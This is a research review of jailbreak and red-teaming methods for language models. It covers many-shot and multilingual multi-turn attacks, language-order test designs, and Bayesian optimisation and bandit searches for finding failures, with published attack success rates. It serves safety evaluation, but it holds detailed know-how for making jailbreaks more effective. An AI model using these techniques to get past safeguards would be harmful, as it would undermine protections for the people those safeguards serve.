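Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real request at the end. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the AdvBench requests with no examples and to 45% with 64. A request counted toward these figures if any of three tries produced a harmful answer.

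Earlier researchers had found that the order of examples in a prompt can considerably change a model's performance on ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues tested whether the same was true here. They took 30 prompts that had succeeded on the same Llama model and on GLM-4-9B, a Chinese open model, shuffled the examples in each and sent them again. Most still worked, and prompts that had failed before shuffling still failed afterwards. They could therefore use Bayesian optimisation to choose the mix of topics in the examples without also searching over their order.

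They call the check preliminary and give no rates, so "most" could mean 17 or 29 of the 30 prompts. They also don't report rerunning the successful prompts unshuffled. Some would fail on a second try anyway, so any failures after shuffling may have nothing to do with order. This makes the main finding a little stronger, since most prompts still worked despite both the shuffling and the ordinary variation between runs.

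Even with exact rates, the check would provide little evidence about languages, because Ma and colleagues did not vary the language. They shuffled examples of the same kind and kept the real request at the end each time. A model's response could be unaffected by the order of similar examples and still change when the prompt ends in Swahili.

### The sequence of turns in a conversation

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) describes MM-ART, a system that automates attacks in which each message is adapted to the model's last reply. It starts from an English opening message written by a person or a model. Another model then writes each follow-up in English, based on the conversation so far. Software translates the messages into the test language and the replies back into English, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the translated replies.

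The Amazon researchers ran five-turn conversations in seven languages on six models: four sizes of Llama 3, Mistral Large 2 and Cohere's Command R+. They used four sets of opening messages, 1,485 messages in total, and weighted the sets equally. A conversation counts as a success at a given turn if the model has produced a harmful answer at or before that turn.

| Language | After 1 turn | After 5 turns | Rise in points |
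|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.6% | 40.9% | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 22.8% | 44.7% | 21.9 |
| French | 24.4% | 48.5% | 24.1 |
| German | 27.7% | 53.0% | 25.3 |
| Arabic | 34.3% | 59.0% | 24.7 |
| Hindi | 38.3% | 65.8% | 27.5 |
| Japanese | 42.2% | 71.1% | 28.9 |

The models were clearly weaker in the three languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. These averaged 38.3% after one turn and 65.3% after five, against 25.0% and 48.7% for Spanish, French and German. The published five-turn average for non-Latin scripts is 68.5%, which excludes Arabic. Japanese was the weakest language on average, although there is plenty of Japanese text on the web. The Llama models did not officially support Japanese.

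Leaving out the two smallest Llama models, Singhania and colleagues report that the success rate grew by 30% to 40% in relative terms between the first and second turns, but by only 5% to 7% between the fourth and fifth. On the remaining four models, the rate rose over five turns from 21% to 36% in English and from 34% to 62% in Japanese. The abstract's claim that models show up to 195% more vulnerabilities than in a single English turn compares the 62% in Japanese with the initial 21% in English.

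Singhania and colleagues describe the effects of language and conversation length as additive, but by the interaction measure used earlier for jailbreaks, the combined effect is slightly larger than the sum of the two. In the table, the rise over five turns is 11.6 points larger in Japanese than in English, and 4.6 points larger in Spanish than in English.

The rise is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation than it looks, because each turn is also an extra attempt. Five independent attempts with a 23.6% chance each would produce at least one harmful answer 74% of the time, far more than the 40.9% measured in English. This calculation is unrealistic because some topics are much harder than others and the turns depend on each other, but it shows that extra attempts alone could account for a rise of this size. The experiment lacks a control with five separate messages on the same topic,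 each sent in a fresh conversation.

The measured risk also depends on the judge. When the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, success rates were four to five times lower, although the non-Latin-script languages remained the weaker group. Singhania and colleagues reviewed examples by hand and concluded that Llama Guard missed many harmful answers.

Another MM-ART finding suggests that language order could matter in conversations. The model refused the opening message 29% of the time, and only 6.6% of those conversations reached a harmful answer by the fifth turn, compared with 54.7% of all conversations. The proposed explanation is that the refusal stays in the text the model reads at every later turn. If so, opening in a language in which the model tends to refuse could protect it when the user later switches to one in which its safeguards are weaker. However, the messages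 that drew an early refusal may simply have been less likely to lead to a harmful answer anyway, and MM-ART can't test the idea because each of its conversations stays in one language.

### Switching languages between two turns

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing language order in *Cognitive Overload*. They built two-turn conversations from AdvBench and a smaller set of 55 harmful requests. The first turn was a harmless question about a keyword from the harmful request, and the second was the request itself. In one version, the question was in English and the request in another language. The other version reversed the order. They tested 11 models, with up to 52 languages besides English.

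The researchers inserted a relevant Wikipedia passage in place of the model's own answer to the harmless question in the first turn, so that a needless refusal there could not influence the result.

The models were more vulnerable when English came first and the other language second than when they received the same foreign-language request on its own. These attacks also tended to succeed more often when the other language's word order differed more from that of English. When the order of the two languages was reversed, the models refused in most cases.

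The harmful request always came second, so reversing the order of the languages also changed the language of that request. A model that is worse at refusing in Gujarati than in English would produce the same pattern even if the first turn had no effect. The result therefore doesn't prove that English-first conversations are more dangerous.

The comparison with a request sent alone leaves a similar doubt, because the two-turn version added a harmless question and a long passage as well as a change of language. An experiment to separate their effects would need a conversation held entirely in the second language, with the same question and the same passage content.

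Xu and colleagues translated each answer into English with a free translation model and counted it as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. This probably inflated the foreign-language success rates too, because gibberish counted as harmful, as it did under the *Minionese* rule, and so did refusals that the translation worded in an unexpected way.

### A design that isolates language order

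Searches found no study that rearranges the languages while keeping the content fixed. Each experiment above either left the languages unchanged or changed their arrangement together with something else, such as the amount of mixing, the position of the harmful request, the wording or the number of turns.

A cleaner test could put the same request into a message three times, once each in Bengali, Italian and Swahili. Three languages can come in six orders. All six messages contain the same three translations, so they have the same languages, wording, length and amount of mixing, and every position holds the same content. Only the sequence differs. Suppose the tester sends 100 requests in all six orders and gets these invented success rates:

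| Group 1 | Success rate | Group 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, Italian, Swahili | 30% | Italian, Bengali, Swahili | 30% |
| Italian, Swahili, Bengali | 25% | Swahili, Italian, Bengali | 25% |
| Swahili, Bengali, Italian | 20% | Bengali, Swahili, Italian | 20% |
| Average | 25% | Average | 25% |

In this example, only the last language affects the rate. The rate is 30% when Swahili comes last and averages 22.5% when it comes first or second. With Italian, the rate is 20% when it comes last and averages 27.5% when it comes first or second.

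The grouping helps to separate the effect of a language's position from the effect of which language it follows. Within each group, every language appears exactly once in each position. If a language's position raises or lowers the success rate by a fixed number of points, both groups are affected equally and their averages match, as they do here. A gap between the averages would suggest that it matters which language follows which. For instance, if the model were weakest when Swahili came directly after Italian, group 1 would have the higher average, because it contains both orders with that pair.

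The tester should compare different language orders on the same request, because requests vary so much in difficulty that the variation can easily hide an effect of order. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries* (2023), the content of a question affected the chance of a jailbreak far more than an instruction to answer in a particular language did.

Testing two orders on the same requests can give stronger evidence of a difference than testing them on separate sets, even when each order's success rate is unchanged. In group 1, one order has a success rate of 30% (Swahili last) and another has 20% (Swahili first). If these rates came from separate sets of 100 requests, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. If they came from the same 100 requests, 15 might succeed in both orders, 65 fail in both, 15 succeed only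 with Swahili last, and 5 succeed only with Swahili first. Only the 20 requests whose outcome changed provide evidence about which order is more dangerous, and chance would split them at least as unevenly as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time.

To test all six orders together, the tester can shuffle the six outcomes thousands of times among the orders within each request. If order makes no difference, the shuffled data should often show as much variation between orders as the real data. Each message also needs several runs in fresh conversations. Five runs of 100 requests in six orders would take 3,000 queries per model.

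The languages need to suit the model, because if it refuses almost everything, the experiment can't show whether order has an effect. For example, in the single-message tests in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, only a DeepSeek model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). A small pilot could identify languages and requests with attack success rates well away from both 0% and 100%.

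A model may tend to reply in the last language it read, so changing the order of languages could also change the language of the answer. That would be a real effect of order, and Addagada's results suggest it could affect how usable the answers are. But a judge that is less accurate in Bengali than in Italian could create an apparent order effect by itself. The tester should therefore record the language of each answer and have native speakers check a sample in each language.

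Repeating a request three times is also artificial, and an effect found this way might not carry over to messages where only one part is harmful. A larger version of the design would cover such messages by combining two harmless questions with one harmful request, each in a different language. Placing the harmful request first, second or third and using all six language orders gives 18 messages per request. These form nine pairs in which the harmful request keeps the same language and position, while the two harmless questions keep their places and swap languages. For example, the request could stay in Swahili in the middle, with Bengali before it and Italian after it in one message, and the reverse in the other.

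The same approach fixes the problem in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. In a three-turn conversation, the final request can stay in Swahili while the two harmless turns before it, one in Bengali and one in Italian, swap languages. The tester would have to write the assistant's earlier replies in advance, as Xu and colleagues did, with the same content in both orders. Otherwise, an early refusal could change the rest of the conversation, and the comparison would no longer isolate language order.

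## What theory predicts for random selection and Bayesian optimisation

Measuring an effect of order takes thousands of queries, but a tester who only wants to find failures can often stop much sooner. How soon depends on the search method. Random selection is the natural baseline because the expected number of queries is easy to calculate.

### How long random selection takes

Take the earlier example of one harmful request and ten languages, with 720 ordered arrangements of three languages. Suppose that 36 of them (5%) always get a harmful answer and the rest never do. If the tester draws arrangements at random without repeats, the expected number of tries up to and including the first success is

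(N + 1) / (K + 1)

where N is the number of candidates and K is the number that succeed. Here it is 721/37, or about 19.5 tries. To see why, imagine all 720 arrangements laid out in the random order in which the tester would try them. The 36 successes divide the 684 failures into 37 stretches, counting those before the first success and after the last. Each stretch has the same average length, 684/37 or about 18.5 failures, and the success that ends the first stretch adds one more try.

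If order makes no difference, the tester can ignore it and draw from the 120 sets of three languages. The 36 successful arrangements then correspond to 6 successful sets, and the expected wait is 121/7, or about 17.3 tries. Searching the ordered arrangements instead, a space six times larger, adds only about two tries because 5% of candidates succeed in both spaces. If the tester allowed repeats, the expected wait would be exactly 20 tries in either space. Avoiding repeats shortens it slightly because each failure removed raises the share of successes among the remaining candidates, and this share rises faster in a smaller pool.

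The gap is wider for unlucky searches. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a search needs 57 tries with the 720 arrangements and 47 with the 120 sets.

Random selection can therefore safely vary the order of the languages even when nobody knows whether order matters. Fixing the order is riskier because, if all 36 successes had Arabic last, a tester who always listed the languages alphabetically would never find one.

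### Pooling results across languages

If a request counts as broken when it succeeds in any of several languages, the pooled rate depends on how much the successful requests overlap between languages. If 10% of requests succeed in each of twelve languages, the pooled rate is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, when the results are independent, and 10% when the same requests succeed in every language.

The early translation tests fall between these extremes. Plain requests worked on ChatGPT 10.19% of the time on average across the nine MultiJail languages. If success in each language had been independent, at least 62% of requests would have worked in one or more languages. If every request that worked in any language had also worked in Bengali, the weakest one, that share would have been Bengali's 28.25%. The actual share was 44.76%. The four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues tried on GPT-4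 were closer to independent, with a measured combined rate of 79% against the 84% that independence would have given.

Correlation also affects what the tester should try next. If outcomes in different languages are independent, the chance of success after a refusal in one language is still 10% in the next. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is zero, so the tester should move on to another request. Random selection does not take earlier refusals into account.

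### One step of Bayesian optimisation

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies Bayesian optimisation to red-teaming. The search begins with randomly chosen inputs, then repeats three steps. First, it fits a surrogate model, a predictive model that takes little compute to run, to all the results so far. Next, it uses the surrogate to calculate an acquisition score for each remaining candidate, which estimates how useful it would be to test that candidate next. Finally, it tests the candidate with the highest score.

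The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that the scores of any group of candidates jointly follow a normal distribution. It gives each candidate a predicted score and a variance, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. A similarity function, or kernel, sets how strongly the scores of two candidates are correlated. Xie and Chen (2025), in *From Sorting Algorithms to Scalable Kernels*, call the kernel the "central design lever" of the method because it determines how a result for one candidate changes the predictions for the others.

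Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the general formulas for updating the predictions. They are simple when there is only one result. Suppose that before any tests every candidate has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the first test, on candidate x₁, gives a score of y. Then for any candidate x,

mean = k(x, x₁) × y / (1 + s²)

variance = 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + s²)

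where k is the similarity and s² is the noise variance, which allows for the same test giving different scores on different occasions.

As an example, let scores run from −1 to 1, as they do in the work by Lee and colleagues, with anything above 0 counting as harmful. The noise variance is 0.25. The tester sends a request in language A and gets a clear success, with a score of 1. Language B has a similarity of 0.8 to A, and language C has a similarity of 0.1. The updated predictions are:

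| Language | Mean | Variance | Mean + 1 standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.200 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.488 | 1.34 | 2.04 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.992 | 1.08 | 2.07 |

The success in A greatly raises the prediction for B but barely changes the prediction for C, which remains almost as uncertain as before.

The acquisition rule uses these numbers to choose the next candidate. A rule that uses only the mean picks A again. Srinivas and colleagues call this "too greedy too soon", since it tends to keep the search near the first good result. Their own rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) to the mean, so that it can also pick uncertain candidates. It picks B with a multiple of one and C with a multiple of two, switching at about 1.9.

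The version of the rule with a proven guarantee explores even more. With 720 candidates and a guarantee that holds with 90% probability, the multiple of the standard deviation starts at about 4.3 and grows slowly as the search continues.

Another common rule, expected improvement, calculates the average amount by which a candidate's score would exceed the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. In the example, this gives 0.13 for B and about 0.10 for both A and C, so it picks B.

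Standard Bayesian optimisation looks for the single best candidate, but red-teamers want many different failures. Lee and colleagues therefore changed expected improvement by capping the score to beat at the threshold for harm, so a new failure does not have to be worse than the worst one found so far. They also subtracted a penalty for wording that resembles failures already found.

### Similarity between languages and between orders

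The example took the similarities as given, but a tester has to choose them before there is much data. For languages, the simplest option is to treat every pair as equally different. A success in Bengali then changes the prediction for Hindi no more than the prediction for Italian. The tester can instead calculate similarity from features such as script, language family or the amount of training text. The calculation could also use the target model's general accuracy in each language, since Atil and colleagues found a link between accuracy and safety.

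Lee and colleagues calculated similarity from sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This could work badly for a multilingual search, because some embedding models are trained to give translations of a sentence nearly the same numbers. A request in Swahili would then have almost the same embedding as the same request in Italian. That suits a target whose failures depend on what is requested, but not one whose failures depend on the language.

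Orders need a different measure. In *Bayesian Optimization over Permutation Spaces*, Deshwal, Belakaria and colleagues (2021) use the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of items that two orders put in opposite sequence. They tried two kernels built on it. The Mallows kernel is e^(−l × distance), where l sets how fast similarity falls as distance grows. The Kendall kernel is the number of pairs in the same sequence minus the number in opposite sequence, divided by the total number of pairs.

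The table below compares five language orders with the reference order (Bengali, Italian, Swahili), using l = 0.5. The last column repeats the invented success rates from the earlier example, in which only the last language affected success and the reference order succeeded 30% of the time.

| Order | Distance | Mallows similarity | Kendall similarity | Invented success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
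| Italian, Bengali, Swahili | 1 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 30% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Italian | 1 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 20% |
| Italian, Swahili, Bengali | 2 | 0.37 | −0.33 | 25% |
| Swahili, Bengali, Italian | 2 | 0.37 | −0.33 | 20% |
| Swahili, Italian, Bengali | 3 | 0.22 | −1.00 | 25% |

Both kernels give the top two orders the same similarity to the reference, but one order has the same success rate as the reference and the other has the lowest rate of all, so neither kernel predicts success rates well here. A kernel that compared the languages in each position, with most weight on the last position, would fit better.

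The Kendall kernel gives an order and its reverse a similarity of −1, so a success with one counts as evidence against the other. It can represent a success rate that rises steadily as Swahili moves towards the end, but not one that jumps only when Swahili comes last. Deshwal and colleagues point out that the Mallows kernel can approximate any pattern given enough results.

The setting l also matters. *Space-filling foldover designs for order-of-addition experiments under Kendall tau distance criteria* (2026) considers the case where similarity falls so fast with distance that only very close orders remain strongly correlated. With l = 3, even swapping two neighbouring languages reduces the similarity to 0.05, so testing one order barely helps predict the result of another.

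These kernels compare different orders of the same items. A search over triples drawn from ten languages also needs a measure of how similar two sets of languages are, and a rule for combining it with the measure for order. Xie and Chen designed a faster kernel for long orders, where comparing every pair becomes slow, but speed matters less here because ten languages have only 45 pairs.

### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

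The tree-structured Parzen estimator is a form of Bayesian optimisation that handles unordered options such as languages without a hand-built similarity measure. It estimates which options are common among good results and which are common among the rest. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a review, contrasts this with the Gaussian process, which predicts the score from the candidate.

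Watanabe (2023) describes the procedure in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*. The software splits past tests into a better and a worse group and estimates how often each option occurs in each group. It then draws candidates from the better group's distribution and tests the one with the highest ratio of better-group to worse-group estimates.

Suppose a tester has sent 20 three-language messages and 4 got harmful answers. Swahili came last in 3 of those 4 successes and in 4 of the 16 failures. Italian came last in none of the successes and in 4 of the failures. The estimator smooths these counts to avoid ruling out a language on so little evidence. With a typical setting, it assigns 80% of each past test's weight to the language used and spreads the other 20% evenly over the remaining nine. For the last position, the ratio of a language's smoothed frequency among successes to its smoothed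 frequency among failures is then about 2.8 for Swahili, 0.1 for Italian, and 1 for any language that has never come last.

The even spread treats all other languages as equally different from the one used, so a success in Bengali still does not favour Hindi over the remaining languages. The estimator also explores little because it draws candidates from the distribution for the better group, where Swahili has most of the weight. The search would therefore rarely reach a language that has not yet come last.

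A simple version of the estimator handles each position separately. If Italian then Swahili succeeds, and so does Bengali then Thai, it also favours Italian then Thai, which may never have worked. Watanabe recommends a multivariate version that scores whole combinations. This version can detect whether the effect of one language depends on which language came before it, but it needs more results to do so.

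Giving each position its own list of languages also allows arrangements that repeat a language. Deshwal and colleagues criticise this as wasteful for permutations. With three positions and ten languages, the waste is modest because 720 of the 1,000 combinations are valid. For a message that uses all ten languages, only about 3.6 million of the 10 billion combinations are valid.

A more basic problem is that yes-or-no verdicts can steer the search towards arbitrary inputs. Standard software puts a fixed share of past tests into the better group, for example the top 10%. If the first 20 tests all end in refusals with the same score, that group consists of two arbitrary refusals, and the search favours inputs that resemble them. A graded score, like the 0 to 100 scale in *CART*, reduces ties, so the estimator can tell some better tests from worse ones before the first success.

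In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) used the multivariate version to choose among ready-made prompt parts for ordinary tasks. They note that such a surrogate can only search a fixed set of proposals. In a multilingual search, it could find the best arrangement of ten given languages but could not introduce an eleventh language or a new wording.

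### Bandits

Bandit methods fall between random selection and Bayesian optimisation. The simplest bandits keep a separate tally for each option, so a result for one option doesn't change the estimates for the others. A Gaussian process with all similarities between options set to zero behaves the same way. With that setting, B and C in the worked example would have stayed at mean 0 and variance 1 after the success in A.

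Even this limited learning can help a lot. Suppose requests succeed 50% of the time in one of ten languages and 5% of the time in the other nine, and the tester has 100 queries. Choosing languages at random produces 9.5 successes on average. A crude alternative is to try each language five times, then use the remaining 50 queries on the one with the most successes. This rule picks the 50% language about 83% of the time and produces about 26 successes on average. A proper bandit would shift its queries gradually instead of all at once. If all ten languages had a success rate of 9.5%, the crude rule would average the same number of successes as random selection.

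How the options are defined matters more than which bandit algorithm is used. If each of the 720 arrangements is a separate option, most are never tried in 200 queries, and the search is close to random. If each option is instead a language in the last position, there are ten options, each covering 72 arrangements. The bandit can then quickly learn which language should come last, but it learns nothing about the other two positions.

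Contextual bandits remove part of this limitation by predicting success from features of each option, which lets them generalise from one option to another, as Bayesian optimisation does. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, used one to search over 8 trillion combinations of harmful requests and jailbreak tactics. At each step, the software draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network predicts how well each would do. The software then draws a random score for each combination from around its prediction, with a wider spread where the prediction is less certain, and tests the combination with the highest score. This rule, called Thompson sampling, sometimes picks uncertain options over ones with higher predictions.

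### When guidance should help

Guided search helps most when failures cluster. Suppose that all 36 successful arrangements are among the 72 that end in Swahili. Random selection would need about 97 tries on average to find five successes, while a search that kept to Swahili-last arrangements after its first success would need about 27. A real search would be slower, because a single success doesn't show which feature of the message was responsible. Most of the saving comes after the first success, since the search has only refusals to learn from until then.

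If failures are scattered instead, guidance is useless. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) summarises the "no free lunch" theorems as showing that no search method can be expected to beat random performance without some information about the problem. Igel and Toussaint give the precise condition in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If every way of reassigning the successes and failures among the arrangements is equally likely, all methods that avoid repeats have the same average performance. After any number of tests, each untried arrangement is as likely to succeed as any other.

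Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, proved that only a negligible share of all possible classes of problems meet the shuffling condition, and argued that practical ones are unlikely to. Multilingual failures therefore plausibly have some structure, but a given search method may not be able to exploit it. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives a more useful condition, which is that neighbouring candidates have similar scores. Searching near good candidates can then beat blind search. Experiments are needed to establish whether models fail similarly in languages that the search method treats as similar.

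The possible saving also depends on how often candidates succeed. Perfect guidance could save one try in two when half of all candidates succeed, and 19 in 20 when 5% do. When one in a thousand succeeds, the possible saving is larger, but a search with yes-or-no verdicts may use up its budget before it has any success to learn from. Guidance then has to come from graded scores, or from refusals that make similar candidates less promising.

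With a small budget, a search has few queries to learn from. The Parzen estimator in Optuna, a widely used software package, makes its first ten queries at random by default, so half of a 20-query search would be random. Watanabe compared versions of the estimator on budgets of up to 200 queries.

The theory also explains why similarity between candidates matters more than the size of the search space. Srinivas and colleagues prove an upper bound on total regret, which is the sum over the search of how far each chosen candidate falls short of the best one. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 120 sets to 720 arrangements raises it only slightly. It also grows with how much the search can still learn about the scores, and a few tests reveal most of this when candidates are closely related. If all the similarities are zero, testing one candidate reveals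 nothing about the others, and the bound is too loose to guarantee any advantage over random selection.

Noise makes each test less informative. In the worked example, where the noise variance was 0.25, the success in A raised the prediction for B to 0.64. The prediction would be 0.40 with a noise variance of 1 and 0.16 with a variance of 4. Targets that answer differently each time and judges that make mistakes both add noise.

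de Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012), in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations*, compared the theoretical rates of learning. With noise, regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t after t tests, so halving it takes about four times as many. Without noise, it can shrink exponentially fast. The tester can reduce noise by repeating each test, but every repeat uses up a query.

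A wrong similarity measure can be worse than assuming no similarity at all. Suppose the search in the worked example uses mean plus one standard deviation, so it tries B next. Trying B produces a clear refusal, with a score of −1. Because the kernel links A and B closely, the refusal lowers the prediction for A from 0.80 to 0.44. If C also has a similarity of 0.1 to B, the search now moves to C, even though A has produced the only success. If A and B are in fact unrelated, this move is a mistake, and a kernel with zero similarity between them would have returned the search to A.

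A tester can limit this damage by mixing in random queries. If every second query is random, the search takes on average at most about twice as long as pure random selection to find its first success, however poor the kernel is. In the example with 720 arrangements, that is at most about 39 tries instead of 19.5.

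## Trials that compare search strategies

A fair trial of search strategies needs the same candidates, target, judge and query budget for each strategy. It also needs repeated runs, because luck has a large effect on short searches. If 5% of candidates make the target fail, random selection finds 10 failures in 200 queries on average, but it finds 15 or more about 8% of the time. A single run in which a guided search finds 15 is therefore weak evidence that the guidance helped.

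The budget has to cover every query a method uses, including those that tune its settings or train its predictive model. If a guided search also gets a classifier's rating of each candidate, the baseline should get the same ratings, because testing the highest-rated candidates might work just as well without learning from the results.

The trial should also count distinct failures, because a guided search can reach a high success rate by exploiting one weakness repeatedly.

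### Bayesian optimisation against random selection

Lee and colleagues' 2023 trial comes closest to following these rules. They sent BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, 20,000 messages from each of five pools of chat messages. A message counted as a success if a classifier rated the resulting exchange as offensive. They ran the random and Bayesian methods three times each and averaged the results.

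Lee and colleagues also tested two methods that knew how offensive the classifier found each message on its own. One was a fixed ranking, which sent the 20,000 most offensive messages. The other was a Bayesian search that used the ratings as an extra feature. The success rates per query were:

| Pool (number of messages) | Random | Bayesian | Ranking by classifier | Bayesian with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
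| Written by the model Bloom (1 million) | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Written by the model OPT-66B (500,000) | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 conversations (116,000) | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue (63,000) | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

Without the ratings, the Bayesian search beat random selection on every pool, by a factor of 2 to 13. Some of the gains were smaller because the pools contained few failures. At a failure rate of 1.1%, the whole ConvAI2 pool should contain about 1,300 failures, so no method could exceed a rate of about 6.4% in 20,000 queries. The Bayesian search found roughly two thirds of those failures after testing about a sixth of the pool.

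The Bayesian search's advantage over the fixed ranking was smaller when both methods had the ratings. The search still did clearly better on the two machine-written pools, but it tied on ConvAI2 and led by only 0.3 points on Bot Adversarial Dialogue. On those last two pools, the ratings already contained nearly all the information the search could use.

A fixed ranking can also mislead. When Lee and colleagues tried to elicit toxic text from GPT-3, the highest-rated prompts succeeded 24.0% of the time, less often than random ones (34.1%). The Bayesian search that used the same kind of ratings reached 59.1%, because it could learn from the results how the ratings related to success. This is the strongest evidence in the trial for learning during a search. Ranking languages by how little training text they have could cause a similar problem in multilingual testing. On Llama 3.3, that ranking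 would put English last, even though the model gave harmful answers more often in English than in translation.

Lee and colleagues measured diversity by how much the wording of the successful messages overlapped. On all five pools, the successful messages from the basic Bayesian search overlapped slightly less than those from random selection, so the search's higher success rate did not come from near-copies. Its penalty for repeated wording probably helped keep the overlap low. On the OPT-66B pool, adding the ratings raised the success rate from 11.4% to 52.5% but raised the overlap score from 44.3 to 51.0.

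The weak point of the trial is its judge, the same classifier that had rated the messages beforehand. It read each message together with the reply, so an offensive message could have counted as a success even when the reply was harmless. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the offensive messages from two pools. The Bayesian search with ratings then found about twice as many failures as the ranking on the Bloom pool (6.4% against 3.1%), and both methods found the same number on ConvAI2 (3.4%).

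The reported rates are much higher for a version that replaces words in the messages, such as 39.1% on the Bloom pool. That version could send messages that were not in the pool, so it and random selection did not draw on the same candidates. Two rival methods also had an advantage, because they used the chatbot's replies to the entire pool, which took a million extra queries for Bloom.

### More successes or more distinct failures

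In the clearest recent comparison with random selection, Zymet and colleagues tested the contextual bandit described earlier. Each attack combined a harmful request with a jailbreak tactic, and another language model wrote the two up as a message. The baseline, an earlier system called WildTeaming, combined requests and tactics at random. Both systems used the same collection of texts, attacking model and judge, and made 10,000 attempts on each target.

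Zymet and colleagues ran the bandit with two settings. The "subtle" one explores widely, while the "aggressive" one concentrates on what has already worked. The table gives the number of successful attacks, followed by the number of distinct requests among them:

| Target | Random | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 / 2,408 | 3,626 / 3,021 | 5,673 / 2,613 |
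| Llama 3 70B | 876 / 864 | 1,552 / 1,321 | 4,500 / 1,052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 / 1,763 | 2,465 / 2,240 | 5,579 / 1,900 |

The aggressive bandit had by far the most successes, but the subtle one got the most distinct requests answered on all three targets. On Llama 3 70B, the aggressive bandit succeeded about five times as often as random selection but got only 22% more distinct requests answered. On average, it got each of these requests answered more than four times, with different tactics.

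The result changes again when diversity is measured by tactics, with the aggressive bandit the most diverse of the three strategies. Its successful attacks against Llama 3 70B used 2,933 distinct tactics, compared with 1,414 for the subtle bandit and 876 for random selection. The subtle setting would suit a developer who wants to know which topics need more safety training, while the aggressive setting would suit one who wants many ways of attacking a known weak topic.

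The aggressive bandit repeated itself less when each attack combined a request with three tactics instead of one. On Mistral, it got 3,663 distinct requests answered with three tactics and 2,613 with one. The random baseline got 2,387.

Zymet and colleagues trained the bandit on Mistral, then ran it on Llama 3 70B for 5,000 attempts without further training. It succeeded 18.4% of the time in the subtle setting and 25.4% in the aggressive one, compared with 8.8% for random combination. A tester could therefore start a search with what an earlier one learned on a cheaper model, which would help early on, when the search has few successes to learn from. The 10,000 training attempts would still count toward the total number of attempts.

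On HarmBench, the trained bandit got Mistral to answer 100% of requests and Llama 3 70B to answer 93.4%, while the best rival attack method got 97.6% and 67.2%. The rival figures come from an earlier paper, and the bandit could try each request up to 150 times. With that many independent tries, a 2% chance of success per try would be enough to get 95% of requests answered. These rates are therefore much weaker evidence that the bandit's guidance helps than the direct comparison with random combination.

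### Searches over topics, styles and system prompts

Three other studies use guided search, but their main results don't isolate what the guidance contributed.

In *PANDAS*, a paper on many-shot jailbreaking, Ma and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to decide how often the invented exchanges in a prompt should come from each of 12 harmful topics. The usual method draws from all the topics equally often, which is a strong baseline because earlier researchers had found that a broad range of topics works better than a narrow one. They ran the search separately for each target model, starting with the equal mixture. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search settled on mixtures that still covered several topics but drew more heavily on a few, such as regulated content.

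The full *PANDAS* method raised the success rate on AdvBench from 45.0% to 74.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 exchanges in the prompt. The rate rose from 36.2% to 40.6% for GLM-4-9B and from 10.6% to 13.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The full method also changes the wording of the exchanges in two ways, so these comparisons can't show how much of the gain came from the search. They match the number of exchanges and the number of tries per request, but don't count the queries used to find the mixture.

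A multilingual tester could apply the same idea to the proportions of languages in a mixed message. Ten languages need only ten proportions, and a small change in one should usually change the success rate only slightly, so a Gaussian process would suit this search. The search would not cover the order of the languages.

In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten attacking models, each in one style, such as slang, role play or uncommon dialects. A bandit algorithm then used the target's earlier answers to choose which model would write the next attack. They tested two rules for this choice. One picks a random style 10% of the time and otherwise picks the style with the best record. The other, UCB, adds a bonus to the scores of styles it has rarely tried.

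With ten tries per request, both versions broke more than 85% of the AdvBench test requests on every target, including GPT-4o. Ten tries would produce high rates without any learning, though. The last column below shows what ten independent tries would achieve if each had the single-try success rate of the UCB version:

| Target | One try | Ten tries, measured | Ten independent tries, calculated |
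|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.7% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.8% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 92.2% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.8% | 93.3% | 97.1% |

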